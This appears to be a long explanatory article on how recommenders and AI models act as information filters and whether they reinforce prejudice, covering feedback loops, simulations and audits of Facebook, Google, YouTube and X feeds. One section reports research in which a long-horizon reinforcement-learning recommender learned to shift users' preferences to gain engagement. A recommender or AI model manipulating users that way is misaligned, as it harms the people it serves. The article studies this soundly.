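# Personal information filters, AI assistants and the reinforcement of prejudice

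## What personal information management says about filters

Personal information management (PIM) is the practice and study of how people acquire, keep, organise, find and use information for their own purposes. It covers everyday things such as paper files, email, bookmarks, calendars and the document that somebody knows is on one of two computers. The phrase dates from the 1980s. A research community that identified with the field formed later, helped by a workshop of thirty researchers in January 2005. William Jones's draft chapter *Personal Information Management* (2005) describes the workshop as a response to problems that had fallen between existing disciplines.

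Much of what reaches a person now passes through a filter, meaning any rule or system that decides which incoming items the person sees and in what order. Filters include junk-mail rules and recommenders, which rank items for each user from that user's ratings or past behaviour. An AI assistant (a system built on a language model that answers questions, searches, summarises or sorts) acts as a filter whenever it picks five of fifty web pages to summarise, or three of the morning's emails to mention.

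According to PIM, a filter can make incoming information more relevant to a person, but it may also reinforce the person's prejudices and remove information that the person should see. Experiments are needed to determine whether recommenders and AI assistants have these effects, but the warning is currently too vague to test. PIM has some of the tools for making it more precise.

### Information, need and the word "personal"

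Jones treats everything people do in PIM as work on a mapping between information and need. Finding starts from a need (a phone call to make) and goes to the information that meets it (the number). Keeping goes from information to need, as when a person comes across something, guesses that it will matter later, and flags or files it. A further group of activities, such as tidying folders, works on the mapping itself. *Personal Information Management* (2021), an encyclopedia article that Jones wrote with colleagues, uses the same scheme and adds managing information flow to this last group.

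Most of the mapping is in people's heads, and only a small part, such as folder names and the piles on a desk, is visible. A filter takes over some of the mental part, because it is built on a guess about what the person needs, often made before the person has expressed any need. People hand this over because their attention is scarce. Jones quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Having no filter is therefore rarely a serious option.

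Information can be "personal" in several ways, and the warning about filters belongs to one of them in particular. PIM researchers now usually count six:

- *Owned by me*: the files on a person's own computer.
- *About me*: health or credit records, which other people often hold.
- *Directed toward me*: emails, phone calls, advertisements, pop-ups.
- *Sent by me*: messages, posts, published reports.
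- *Experienced by me*: the pages a person has read, the photographs a person has looked at.
- *Relevant to me*: whatever would matter to the person, including things the person does not know about and ought to.

The warning about filters concerns information "directed toward me". Incoming items compete for attention and some deserve none, but a filter may remove the wrong ones. Much the same technology could help with information "relevant to me", since a recommender that has learnt a person's preferences might bring up things the person would never have thought to look for.

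Search alone cannot fulfil that hope. In *Finding and re-finding*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Keeping Found Things Found*, Jones imagines an ideal search tool that a person could talk to much as they would to a well-trained human assistant, which is close to what AI companies now sell. Jones sees one fundamental limitation in such a tool, which is that people do not always know what they need to find or cannot put it into words. People make some of their most useful finds while looking for something else, as when a person opens a calendar to check the time of one meeting and notices a second. A system that offers information unprompted could make up for this limitation, but it would have to rely on a record of what the person liked before, which creates the danger of reinforcement.

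The warning's usual wording, which puts the two drawbacks side by side, comes from a general encyclopedia entry on PIM that cites no study for it. Jones's 2005 draft lists only three senses of "personal": information people keep for their own use, information about them, and information they have experienced. Neither "directed toward me" nor "relevant to me" is among them, so none of the listed senses covers the warning. The 2007 book comes closer to the warning. Its seventh chapter, *Managing privacy and the flow of information*, opens with the question of what information, and from whom, gets a person's time and attention, and with the advice to manage whole channels rather than single interruptions. In the chapter on finding, Jones also writes of information that "we ought to have experienced", such as an email from a friend that has sat unread for a year or two. Finding a link in that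 email feels different from finding it on a stranger's blog, because the friend sent it to this reader.

That is an "ought" about one's own neglected post, which is much narrower than a claim about prejudice. The warning is therefore best treated as a plausible hypothesis inherited from the field, with no experimental support in the PIM literature described here.

### Keeping decisions and a hundred messages

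*Finders, keepers?* (Jones, 2004) gives a more exact account of how such choices go wrong. It applies the theory of signal detectability, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks where someone has to tell a signal from noise. Jones illustrates the theory with the boy who cried wolf. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether a wolf is there and whether the boy shouts. Shouting at a real wolf is a hit. Staying silent when a wolf is there is a miss, and the sheep suffer. Shouting when there is no wolf is a false alarm (Jones writes "false positive"), which irritates the townspeople and makes them slower to come next time. Staying silent when there is no wolf is a correct rejection and does no harm.

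Jones treats the decision to keep a piece of information the same way. Failing to keep something useful is a miss, and the person later spends time hunting for it or does without. Keeping something useless is a false alarm, which wastes the effort of filing and adds clutter that hides better material and competes for attention. Jones sums up the theory as "damned if you do; damned if you don't". The scheme also covers the choice of channels, such as which newspaper to take, which radio station to set in the car and even which friendships to cultivate. Channel choices are the nearest thing in Jones's account to a modern filter, because a person who drops a newspaper rejects all its future articles without reading them.

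For example, a town planning officer is handling a public consultation on a new cycle lane, which she favours. She receives 100 messages in a day and should see 10 of them, by a standard not yet specified. Her filter shows her 20 messages, including 8 of those 10.

| | Filter shows it | Filter hides it |
|---|---|---|
| She should see it | 8 hits | 2 misses |
| She can do without it | 12 false alarms | 78 correct rejections |

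With the filter, eight of the twenty messages she sees are worth her time. That raises the share of relevant messages from 10 to 40 per cent, but the filter also hides two relevant messages from her.

She could loosen the filter. Suppose that a looser setting shows 32 messages, 9 that matter and 23 that do not. That is one fewer miss and eleven more false alarms. The looser setting is better if a missed objection does more harm than eleven pointless messages, and worse if it does less. No setting is right for everyone, and a designer who knows only how often people complain about clutter will tend to choose a strict one, because people can't see which messages the filter has hidden.

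Jones describes two ways out of the bind. One is to make mistakes less harmful. Storage costs little, so a system can keep everything and let people search for what they passed over. A mail filter does the same when it moves a message to another folder instead of deleting it. But attention stays scarce, and Jones points out that people cannot find again what they forget to look for. Paper filing gives some idea of the losses. Jones cites estimates that 3 per cent of paper documents are misfiled and that 8 per cent of those are never recovered. The other way is to make mistakes rarer by getting better at telling useful information from useless, which is the aim of a filter closely tailored to its user. Jones thought in 2004 that tool-makers had explored this approach less.

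A filter's misses are worse than the ones Jones describes, partly because the user has not seen the missed item. Someone who decides against keeping an article has at least seen it and may remember that it exists. Pre-selection, which means choosing items for a user before the user has seen the full set of candidates, leaves no such memory. The planning officer cannot look for an objection that she has no reason to think anyone sent.

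The other difference is what counts as a signal. Jones defines useless information as information that the person never uses, and says the word carries no value judgment. This works well enough for information a person already keeps, since it eventually becomes clear whether they use it. For a filter, the definition is circular. A hidden message goes unused because the filter hid it, and being unused makes it useless by Jones's definition, which seems to justify hiding it. Any designer who grades a filter by what users open or click runs into some version of this problem. Avoiding it requires a standard for "should see" that does not depend on what the filter let through.

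### Tilt, omission and reinforcement

The table doesn't show whose messages a filter misses. Suppose that six of the ten messages the officer should see come from supporters of the cycle lane and four from opponents, and that two filters each miss two of the ten a day.

Both filters have a hit rate of 80 per cent, and their tables are identical. The first filter's misses fall at random, so on average it lets through 3.2 of the four opposing messages, and opponents still make up 40 per cent of the important mail she reads. The second filter's two misses are both messages from opponents. She sees six messages from supporters and two from opponents, so the opponents' share drops to 25 per cent. Over twenty such working days, the first filter lets through about 64 of the 80 important opposing messages, and the second lets through 40.

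One day's selections are not enough to distinguish a filter that leans from one that misses items at random. A filter with random misses will lose two opponents about 13 per cent of the time (four chances in ten for the first miss, then three in nine for the second), and will do so two days running less than 2 per cent of the time. Evidence of a lean therefore has to come from many selections. One suspicious omission is poor evidence, and most of the anecdotes people tell about their feeds describe only that.

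Three separate measurements come out of this example, and the warning runs them together.

An **omission** is an item that the filter did not show but the user should have seen, by a stated standard. Each filter has two omissions a day. Counting them requires the full set of candidate items and a standard, but no information about the user's opinions.

**Tilt** is how far a selection leans towards the user's existing views, compared with what the same system shows without knowledge of the user. As a formula:

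tilt = (share of agreeing items when the system knows the user) − (share when it does not)

If the second filter, with the officer's history switched off, behaves like the first, then supporters make up 60 per cent of the important messages without her history and 75 per cent with it, a tilt of 15 percentage points. The baseline is the system's own impersonal output rather than an even split, because most of her correspondents favour the lane, and a filter that reflects this is not tilting the selection because of her history.

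**Reinforcement** is a measured strengthening of the user's prior view caused by what the filter showed. Establishing that cause requires a comparison group. For example, two groups of people begin by rating the cycle lane at 6 out of 10. After a month, the average is 7.0 in the group with the personalised filter and 6.6 in the group using the same filter without personal history. The personalised filter has produced 0.4 points of reinforcement. The other 0.6 would have come anyway, perhaps from a good article or a sunny month, but researchers without a comparison group would have attributed the whole 1-point rise to the filter.

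Omission, tilt and reinforcement can each occur without the others. A filter that hides opponents' mail from every employee, whatever the employee thinks, produces omissions but no tilt, because knowledge of the user doesn't change its output. Another filter might show the officer all ten important messages but fill the rest of her screen with cheerful notes from cycling clubs, which is tilt without omission. Tilt need not reinforce anything, since she may have read every objection in the consultation file long before the filter was in use. People can also become more convinced after reading an evenly mixed set of arguments if they look for flaws only in the ones they dislike.

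A study that finds tilt therefore shows only that prejudice had an opportunity to harden, and whether it did still has to be measured. Even measured reinforcement is not necessarily reinforcement of prejudice. If the lane is a good idea and the messages contain good reasons for it, an officer who grows surer of it has learnt something. The complaint is justified when the added confidence comes from the selection and the officer would have lost it after seeing what the filter left out.

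### What a person "should" see

What counts as an omission in the example depends on which ten items somebody decides the person should see. People use "should see" in at least three senses, often without saying which they mean.

On one reading, people should see what they would endorse seeing on reflection. This respects the user and fits the spirit of PIM, where the needs in the mapping are the person's own. Researchers can approximate it by showing people the full set afterwards and asking what they would have wanted. But a reader who dislikes opponents may sincerely approve of a filter that leaves them out, and if that approval settles the matter, the reader's prejudice is being used to justify the filter. This reading therefore has to distinguish what people want in the moment from what they would stand by after thinking it over, and that difference is hard to measure.

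Duties give a firmer standard. Jones and colleagues describe PIM as serving life's roles and responsibilities, such as those of parent, friend, employee and community member. Many roles require people to read things whether they like them or not. Outsiders can often check what someone has to read against a rule or a job description. This standard doesn't apply to the large part of life that no duty covers.

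The third reading concerns what a citizen needs, which is to know enough about public affairs, and other people's views on them, to vote and argue sensibly. Most of the public worry about personalised news draws on this reading. It is also the most open to dispute, because someone other than the reader, who also has views, has to draw up the list of what a citizen needs to know.

The three standards can conflict in the planning officer's inbox. One message is the sixth copy of a form letter against the cycle lane. Her job requires her to read and log every objection, but this one tells her nothing new and she would rather not see it. Another is a newspaper column criticising the mayor, a week before a local election. Her job doesn't require her to read it, and after some thought she has given up election coverage for the sake of her sleep, but by the standard of citizenship she should see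 it because she can vote. The last is a long, rambling email from an old friend. No duty or theory of citizenship requires her to open it, but she would be sorry to have missed it. A filter that shows her only the form letter omits nothing by the standard of duties and one message by each of the others. An omission rate is therefore close to meaningless unless the standard is named, and two studies may report different rates only because they use different standards.

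For mail and other work, a person's duties seem the best starting point for a standard, because an independent person can use them to say what was missing. No one can settle that for news and political questions, so the honest approach is for researchers to state their standard and let readers dispute it.

### Selective exposure, filter bubbles and echo chambers

Three older terms cover neighbouring ground, and writers often use them as if they were one. They differ in who does the narrowing.

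Selective exposure is people's own tendency to choose information that agrees with them. If the filter shows the officer all four opposing messages and she deletes two of them unread, that is selective exposure, which the filter did not cause.

A filter bubble is a narrowed view of the world produced by automatic personalisation. The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term in his 2011 book, *The Filter Bubble*. As CMSWire's *Stepping Out of Our Information Bubbles* summarises his argument, search engines and social networks give people the results they are most likely to want, and people take those results for an unbiased picture and come to believe that their own viewpoint is the popular one. Overestimating a viewpoint's popularity is a separate error from holding it more strongly. Our officer, judging by the important messages on her screen, would estimate that 75 per cent of the people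 who write to her about the lane support it, when the true figure is 60 per cent. She could make that mistake without becoming more supportive of the lane herself. In the terms above, a filter bubble requires tilt, and Pariser predicts that harm will follow from it.

An echo chamber is a social group whose members mostly hear their own opinions back from one another. If the officer's opponents have given up writing to her, the range of views in her messages narrowed before her filter received them. The filter could pass every test on the hundred messages it received, and she would still hear from only one side.

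Tilt compares a system with itself, so it separates the filter's contribution from what the user's friends send and from what the user skips. This separation is clear for a single selection but harder to make over time, because a recommender uses the messages she opened yesterday to choose what to show her tomorrow.

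## How a recommender learns a person's leanings and feeds them back

Readers can click only on the articles a recommender shows them, and it learns from those clicks, so a reader's slight leaning can feed back into its choices many times. Whether the leaning grows depends on a few design choices, which are easiest to see by following one reader. The planning officer is now at home, reading about the cycle lane in a local news app that ranks articles for each user.

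### From a click to the next feed

Most of the signals an app uses to learn a reader's leanings are by-products of her reading, such as which headlines she opens and how long she stays. The app also uses a few deliberate signals, such as a star rating or a tap on "not interested". Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's ranking algorithm of April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

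The app uses these signals to compute a profile, usually a list of numbers. Each article has a matching list. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) shows that many standard recommenders score an article by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the officer's profile has 0.8 for cycling, 0.5 for council politics and 0.1 for parking. A piece on the council's cycle-lane vote, tagged with cycling and council politics, scores 1.3. A piece on shopkeepers who will lose parking spaces, tagged with parking and council politics, scores 0.6. The profile has no entry for her opinion of the lane, but the shopkeepers' piece still appears lower on the page, because the subjects people read about tend to correlate with the side they take.

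That was content-based filtering, which uses the attributes of the items. Collaborative filtering ignores what an article is about and uses the record of who opened what. In its best-known form, matrix factorisation, the system approximates the huge table of users and items as the product of two much smaller tables, one of user profiles and one of item descriptions. If readers' clicks divide between supporters and opponents of the lane, one column in these smaller tables may come to track that division, even though nobody has named the columns or labelled any articles. Collaborative filtering can lead a reader to something she has never tried, since people with similar records may like it, but it can also pass those people's leanings on to her. In its basic form, it has no data on an article that nobody has opened yet, so it is likely to leave out new pieces.

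The recommender then ranks the posts. X, formerly Twitter, published its feed code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). xAI's documentation, *X algorithm*, describes a model that predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post. The post's final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities, so the weights can change which post ranks higher. If a reply counted ten times as much as a like, a post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply would score 0.35, beating a post with chances of 20 and 1 per cent, which would score 0.30. A weight can also lower a post's score. Twitter's earlier formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

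The user then responds only to what is on the screen, and mostly to the items at the top. Chaney and colleagues approximate the effect of position as *n* to the power −0.8, where *n* is the item's place in the list, so the tenth item gets about a sixth of the weight of the first. When the app updates her profile with these clicks, it records her taste mixed with the effect of its own earlier ranking. Chaney and colleagues call this mixture algorithmic confounding.

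### Two viewpoints and four ways to update

Suppose the app carries equal numbers of articles for and against the lane, and the officer always clicks 60 per cent of the articles she sees that support her view and 40 per cent of those that oppose it. Her first feed has 50 articles from each side, so she clicks 30 supporting articles and 20 opposing ones.

If the app weights the next feed by raw clicks, 60 per cent of it will be congenial. She now clicks 36 of 60 congenial articles and 16 of 40 opposing ones, and 36 clicks out of 52 make 69 per cent. In general, if *s* is the congenial share of one feed, the share of the next is

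0.6*s* / (0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*))

Each round multiplies the ratio of congenial to opposing articles by 1.5. Other update rules applied to the same reader give quite different feeds:

| Congenial share of each feed, in per cent | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by raw clicks | 50 | 60 | 69 | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| Corrected for what the app showed | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
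| Always the likelier click | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Raw clicks, with a fifth of slots filled evenly | 50 | 58 | 64 | 68 | 71 | 73 |

By the sixth feed, the raw-click rule has produced a tilt of 38 percentage points above the impersonal 50 per cent, although the person's preference never changed. A much weaker preference would produce the same tilt more slowly. With click rates of 51 and 49 per cent, the rule needs about 51 updates to reach 88 per cent, which takes under two months if the app retrains daily.

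The corrected app divides clicks by showings. It finds rates of 60 and 40 per cent every time, matches the feed to them, and stays at 60. The third app also estimates her rates correctly, but fills every slot with whichever side she is likelier to click, so it needs no loop at all to reach the maximum tilt. It also stops receiving any evidence about the opposing side. If she changed her mind about the lane, nothing in her clicks could reveal it. (In a real feed articles differ in more than viewpoint, and a gripping piece by an opponent may outrank a dull one by a supporter, so the jump would rarely be so clean.)

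In the last row, the app reserves a fifth of the slots and splits them equally between the two sides. At least a tenth of the feed is therefore always opposing, so the congenial share cannot pass 90 per cent. If the app learns from clicks on the whole feed, the share levels off at about 76 per cent, because the reserved slots keep adding opposing clicks to each update.

The feedback loop arises when the recommender counts the officer's clicks without accounting for what it showed her, then repeatedly retrains on the result. Filling every slot with the top-scoring side is a separate design choice that can tilt the feed just as much in a single step. A designer can avoid both and still personalise the feed, so learning the officer's leaning does not by itself make it grow.

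### What people click and what they say they want

All four apps treat a click as a sign of what the officer wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan question this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), using the example of a party guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away. Their model splits the user into an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self, which decides only when there is no such impulse. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, and assume that the platform wants to make users happy but can see only their behaviour.

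Suppose a user's reflective self gets value from ten posts on average before it has had enough, each worth 1.5, and that the time spent on any post would have been worth 1 elsewhere. If half of all posts trigger the impulse to keep scrolling, she overshoots by one post on average, so the visit lasts 11 posts and leaves her 4 points better off. If five posts in six trigger it, the average visit lasts 15 posts and she gains nothing. If the share rises further, visits leave her worse off, and a user who can foresee this stops opening the app. Engagement would climb steadily and then collapse, and the platform would have counted each rise as a success. Longer visits can also mean that posts have become more valuable and users are happier, so the platform can't tell from session length alone whether users are better off.

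An alternative is to ask people what they want to see, as Milli and colleagues did with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked whether the person wanted to see more like each one. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. That difference is small, but an algorithm supposed to find what people like should have done better than chronological order.

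The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by their stated preferences. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because tweets from the other political side had dropped out. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by stated preference might therefore make a feed more one-sided, which fits the worry that a reader may sincerely approve of a filter that hides opponents.

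This exploratory analysis used a tiny pool of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, and people might welcome civil opponents if the pool contained more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets by whether they expressed hostility to the other side, the feed did not show readers extra tweets from their own side. They also cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced users' exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may choose their political company more deliberately than their racial or religious company.

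### When taste responds to the feed

The officer's click rates were fixed, so her app could tilt the feed but could not change her tastes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in each item as a number that may change whenever the system shows the item, and examines whether interests can drift without limit from where they started. It calls the process weakly degenerate if the distance from the starting point is certain to exceed any bound at some time, and strongly degenerate if the distance goes to infinity, eventually staying above any bound.

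Weak degeneracy follows if interest above some threshold always has some chance of rising and interest below it always has some chance of falling, given a technical continuity condition. Even interest that moved up or down by the toss of a coin would qualify, so we can learn little about prejudice from this theorem. The strong version is closer to the usual fear. It also assumes that each step is bounded and that, once interest is extreme, each exposure on average makes it more extreme, increasing strong liking or deepening strong dislike.

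That is a claim about psychology, and the result depends on it. In the simplest version of the model, each showing multiplies interest by 1 + *k*. With *k* at 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and keeps growing. With *k* at −0.1, which describes somebody who tires of the subject, it falls to 0.35 and keeps shrinking. Both kinds of people surely exist. The theorems apply to one user at a time and treat items as independent, so in the model, reading about cycling cannot reduce an interest in parking.

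When a user's interests are self-reinforcing, the recommender affects how fast they drift. Jiang and colleagues simulated 100 items, shown five at a time over 5,000 steps, under five systems. Four of the systems soon narrowed to the five items that exposure reinforced most. Only random selection avoided this, though interests still drifted much more slowly under it. A system that knew the user's current interests perfectly caused faster drift than two that had to learn them by trial. The correction that held the officer's feed at 60 per cent would therefore not be enough here, because an app that accurately follows a user's changing interests also helps to change them.

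Adding randomness did not reliably slow the drift. A little noise added to the perfect predictor sped it up, because chance turned up items that were more reinforcing than those already being shown. Only larger amounts slowed it. A steady supply of new items worked better for the systems that explored, since no single item then had to appear endlessly. In the two systems with perfect knowledge, new items did not stop the drift at any rate the researchers tried.

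Chaney and colleagues isolate the other half of the loop by holding preferences fixed. They simulated communities of 100 users under six recommenders, with each user choosing one new item per step. When the recommenders were trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than ideal recommendations would have made them, and then the effect faded. When they were retrained at every step, the effect kept growing under every system except random recommendation, and users gained nothing from it. Users who benefited least generally resembled their nearest neighbours the most. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for earlier recommendations reduced the sameness and increased users' benefit, much as dividing clicks by showings did for the officer.

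Users in this experiment became more alike, which does not mean that their existing leanings grew stronger. A recommender that steers everyone towards the same popular articles may pull a person away from her own views. The study supports the claim that careless retraining distorts behaviour, but it does not show whether the distortion reinforces users' prejudices.

### Systems that gain by changing the user

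Most recommenders have tried to satisfy only the user's current wishes. Some newer ones use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to maximise engagement over a long period. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that this creates an incentive to change what people like. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, so a system gets more engagement later if it moves users towards the easy ones, and it can learn to do this without any programmer intending it.

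In a test with simulated users, preferences were directions on a circle, and users drifted towards whatever preferences looked convenient given the content they expected to see. Users in two regions of the circle chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The long-horizon system drove users away from their original tastes and into one of those regions. It scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the myopic system, which pushed users the same way but less strongly.

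Carroll and colleagues then scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the start. The myopic system scored 1.99 and the long-horizon system −0.08, so the latter's choices had almost no value by those tastes. The researchers judge whether a shift in tastes is suspect by comparing it with "safe" shifts, such as no change or the change under random recommendations. Training a long-horizon system to keep shifts close to both reduced engagement somewhat, to 5.28, but raised its score by the original tastes to 6.21.

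The random baseline resembles the comparison that defines tilt, since it removes the system's knowledge of the user. It is also debatable, because some changes of taste are education, and a penalty on every unfamiliar shift would discourage those too. The paper acknowledges that its simulated world was built to reward manipulation and that real users may not behave like the simulated ones. The experiment shows that a system can learn to shift preferences as a by-product of pursuing engagement, which is a reason to check for this in deployed systems.

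### Newer simulations and the people in them

Simulations from 2025 and 2026 use more realistic data and retraining schedules. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories and ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining them monthly. They varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always. Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often had more varied consumption at the end of the two years. But each user's consumption became less varied over time, no matter how often they followed the recommendations.

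The paper concludes that the feedback loop narrows consumption. But consumption also narrowed when the simulated users never followed a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the whole cause. The rule for unaided choice may partly explain the narrowing, because it drew 40 per cent of the options from each user's past favourites, 40 per cent from items popular with everyone, and only 20 per cent from unfamiliar items.

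Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated shoppers with language models instead of hand-written rules, using 5,000 for office products and 20,000 for toys over 15 rounds of retraining. They compared conventional recommenders with generative ones, which represent each product as a short string of codes and recommend products by generating those codes one at a time. The generative systems generally narrowed each shopper's recommendations less than the conventional ones did, though the range of codes they produced could still shrink. Larger models kept more of that range. Every simulated shopper had to pick one item from every list, so none could leave out of boredom, which is one of the main ways real customers pressure a shop to change.

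Only some of this work deals with opinions. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 social-media users with opinions between −1 and 1. Users move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion and ignore the rest, so a user at 0.2 is influenced by a post at 0.5 but not by one at 0.7. They may also unfollow people they disagree with and follow people whose recommended posts they agree with. When the system recommended the posts closest to each user's opinion, the network split into like-minded groups before opinions moved apart. Recommendations based on shared contacts more typically produced the opposite order. This difference might help a platform decide when to intervene. The simulation cannot show whether opposing posts ever persuade anybody, because its users ignore posts too far from their own opinion.

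Simulating users with language models does not remove this difficulty, because somebody still writes the models' instructions. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) uses one prompt that tells simulated users to broaden their horizons actively and another that tells them to rely heavily on the recommender. Comparing the two groups can show how the recommender responds to behaviour the researchers chose, but not how many real users behave in either way.

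Matching a simulation to real data helps only with the features that researchers match. Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, fitted their model to data from the social network Mastodon and came within 4 to 6 per cent of structural measures of another network, Bluesky. The model therefore fits who connects with whom well, but this doesn't test what members believe. When they started recommendations at a different time, a measure of clustering differed by 10 per cent among 100 simulated users and by 6 per cent among 5,000. They call such percentages illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts.

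Simulations are seriously limited as evidence for the warning about prejudice. Each has to assume how views respond to exposure before it can run, so none can measure reinforcement in real people. Chaney and colleagues assume that exposure does not change preferences, so reinforcement could not appear in their results. It does appear in the results of Jiang and colleagues, who study users whose interests grow with exposure. Comparing the two studies does not show which kind of user is more common. Simulated feeds also cannot show how much real people take from colleagues, television or what they see on the street. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) adds that recommender simulations vary so much in method, and are so poorly documented, that their results are hard to interpret, generalise or replicate.

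Simulations are more trustworthy about how a recommender works than about how people respond to it. They can show that a given update rule amplifies a fixed preference, as simple arithmetic did for the officer, without exposing anyone to a harmful feed. To learn how feeds affect people, researchers have to randomly vary what real users see. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), written from an industry perspective, calls such experiments the gold standard but notes that they are expensive, that a company can run only a few at once, and that the results may not carry over to a system that keeps changing.

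## What experiments on feeds and search have found

Researchers have tested the warning about filters in two ways. Some compare ranked feeds with unranked ones to see whether ranking favors one side or leaves things out. Others randomly change what people see, then survey their opinions to see whether existing views grow stronger. Most of the studies described here concern American politics, where researchers can estimate which side a source or reader is on.

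### How far the ranking leans

In 2015 three researchers at Facebook, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, tried to work out how much the filter narrowed people's news and how much users narrowed it themselves. As Messing explains in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, they followed shared links through five stages: everything people shared on Facebook, what a user's friends shared, what appeared in the user's feed, what the user clicked, and what the user liked. They attributed any drop in the share of opposing links between the friends' posts and the feed to the ranking, and any drop between the feed and the clicks to the user. They concluded that users' choices narrowed the news more than the ranking did. Critics objected that this ignored the systems that recommend friends, and Messing accepts the criticism.

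Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, later worked with outside academics on a larger set of studies around the 2020 US election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that in one of them, González-Bailón and colleagues tracked political news among 208 million American users. They found that liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less in what the feed showed them than in what it could have shown them, which looks like a filter bubble.

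Messing replied that the difference appears only when researchers count by website, and disappears when they count by story. Suppose a video site hosts one film for the cycle lane and one against it, and supporters watch only the first while opponents watch only the second. A count by site would treat the two groups as sharing a source, even though they have no film in common. If the ranking favours partisan sites over mixed ones such as YouTube, a count by site will show growing segregation even when nobody's stories have become more one-sided. Messing offers this as a possible explanation, and counting by story seems the better measure.

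Two randomised experiments from the same project measured the ranking more directly. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranking but pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's leaning. Facebook feeds then had these mixtures of sources:

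| Share of what users saw, in per cent | Like-minded | Opposing | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ranking | 53.7 | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| Newest first | 48.1 | 18.7 | 33.2 |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2 | 27.9 | 35.9 |

The normal ranking raised the share of like-minded sources by 5.6 percentage points over the newest-first feed, but it raised the share of opposing sources too. Among sources with a clear side, like-minded ones made up 72 per cent in both feeds, so the ranking reduced the share of sources in the middle without changing the balance between the two sides. Most of the one-sidedness was already present in the accounts people had chosen to follow.

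Google's results showed even less sign of tilt. Robertson and colleagues (2023) recorded what Google showed volunteers during the 2018 and 2020 elections and which results they opened. The 2018 sample covered 275 people and 102,114 results, and the 2020 sample covered 418 people and 226,035 results, Northeastern Global News reports. People's politics were only weakly and inconsistently related to the partisan and unreliable sources Google showed them, but more consistently related to the results they opened. Strong partisans on both sides engaged with substantially more partisan and unreliable news than Google had shown them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude*.

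That study was observational and participants typed their own queries, so a strong relationship could have come from their wording as easily as from Google's knowledge of them. A weak relationship is harder to explain that way. Quartz notes that some participants still saw highly partisan and unreliable news on Google, so a weak relationship does not mean that the results were good.

Audits of YouTube disagree more. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. Brown and colleagues had people log in to their own accounts and follow recommendations for more than twenty steps by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first. The slant of the videos correlated modestly with the person's politics, but everyone's recommendations leaned somewhat to the centre-right. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000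 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues, whose automated accounts copied real people's histories, found that an extremist history soon stopped affecting recommendations once the account switched to moderate videos.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that each of several hundred users would have seen in 2023 with and without X's algorithm. With the algorithm on, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats, and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents. Democrats therefore saw more of the other side than they would have in a chronological feed. This shift is not tilt, because it went in the same direction for both groups. Posts by political activists were an exception,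 because in both groups the algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side more strongly.

### What the ranking leaves out

None of these studies starts with a list of posts that people should have seen, so none can give an omission rate, but they do show what kinds of post the ranking removes. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, news organisations wrote 27 per cent of the posts when the order was chronological and 11 per cent when the algorithm was on. Judged by what a citizen needs, this loss is worrying, though how bad it is depends on which stories disappeared and whether readers found them elsewhere.

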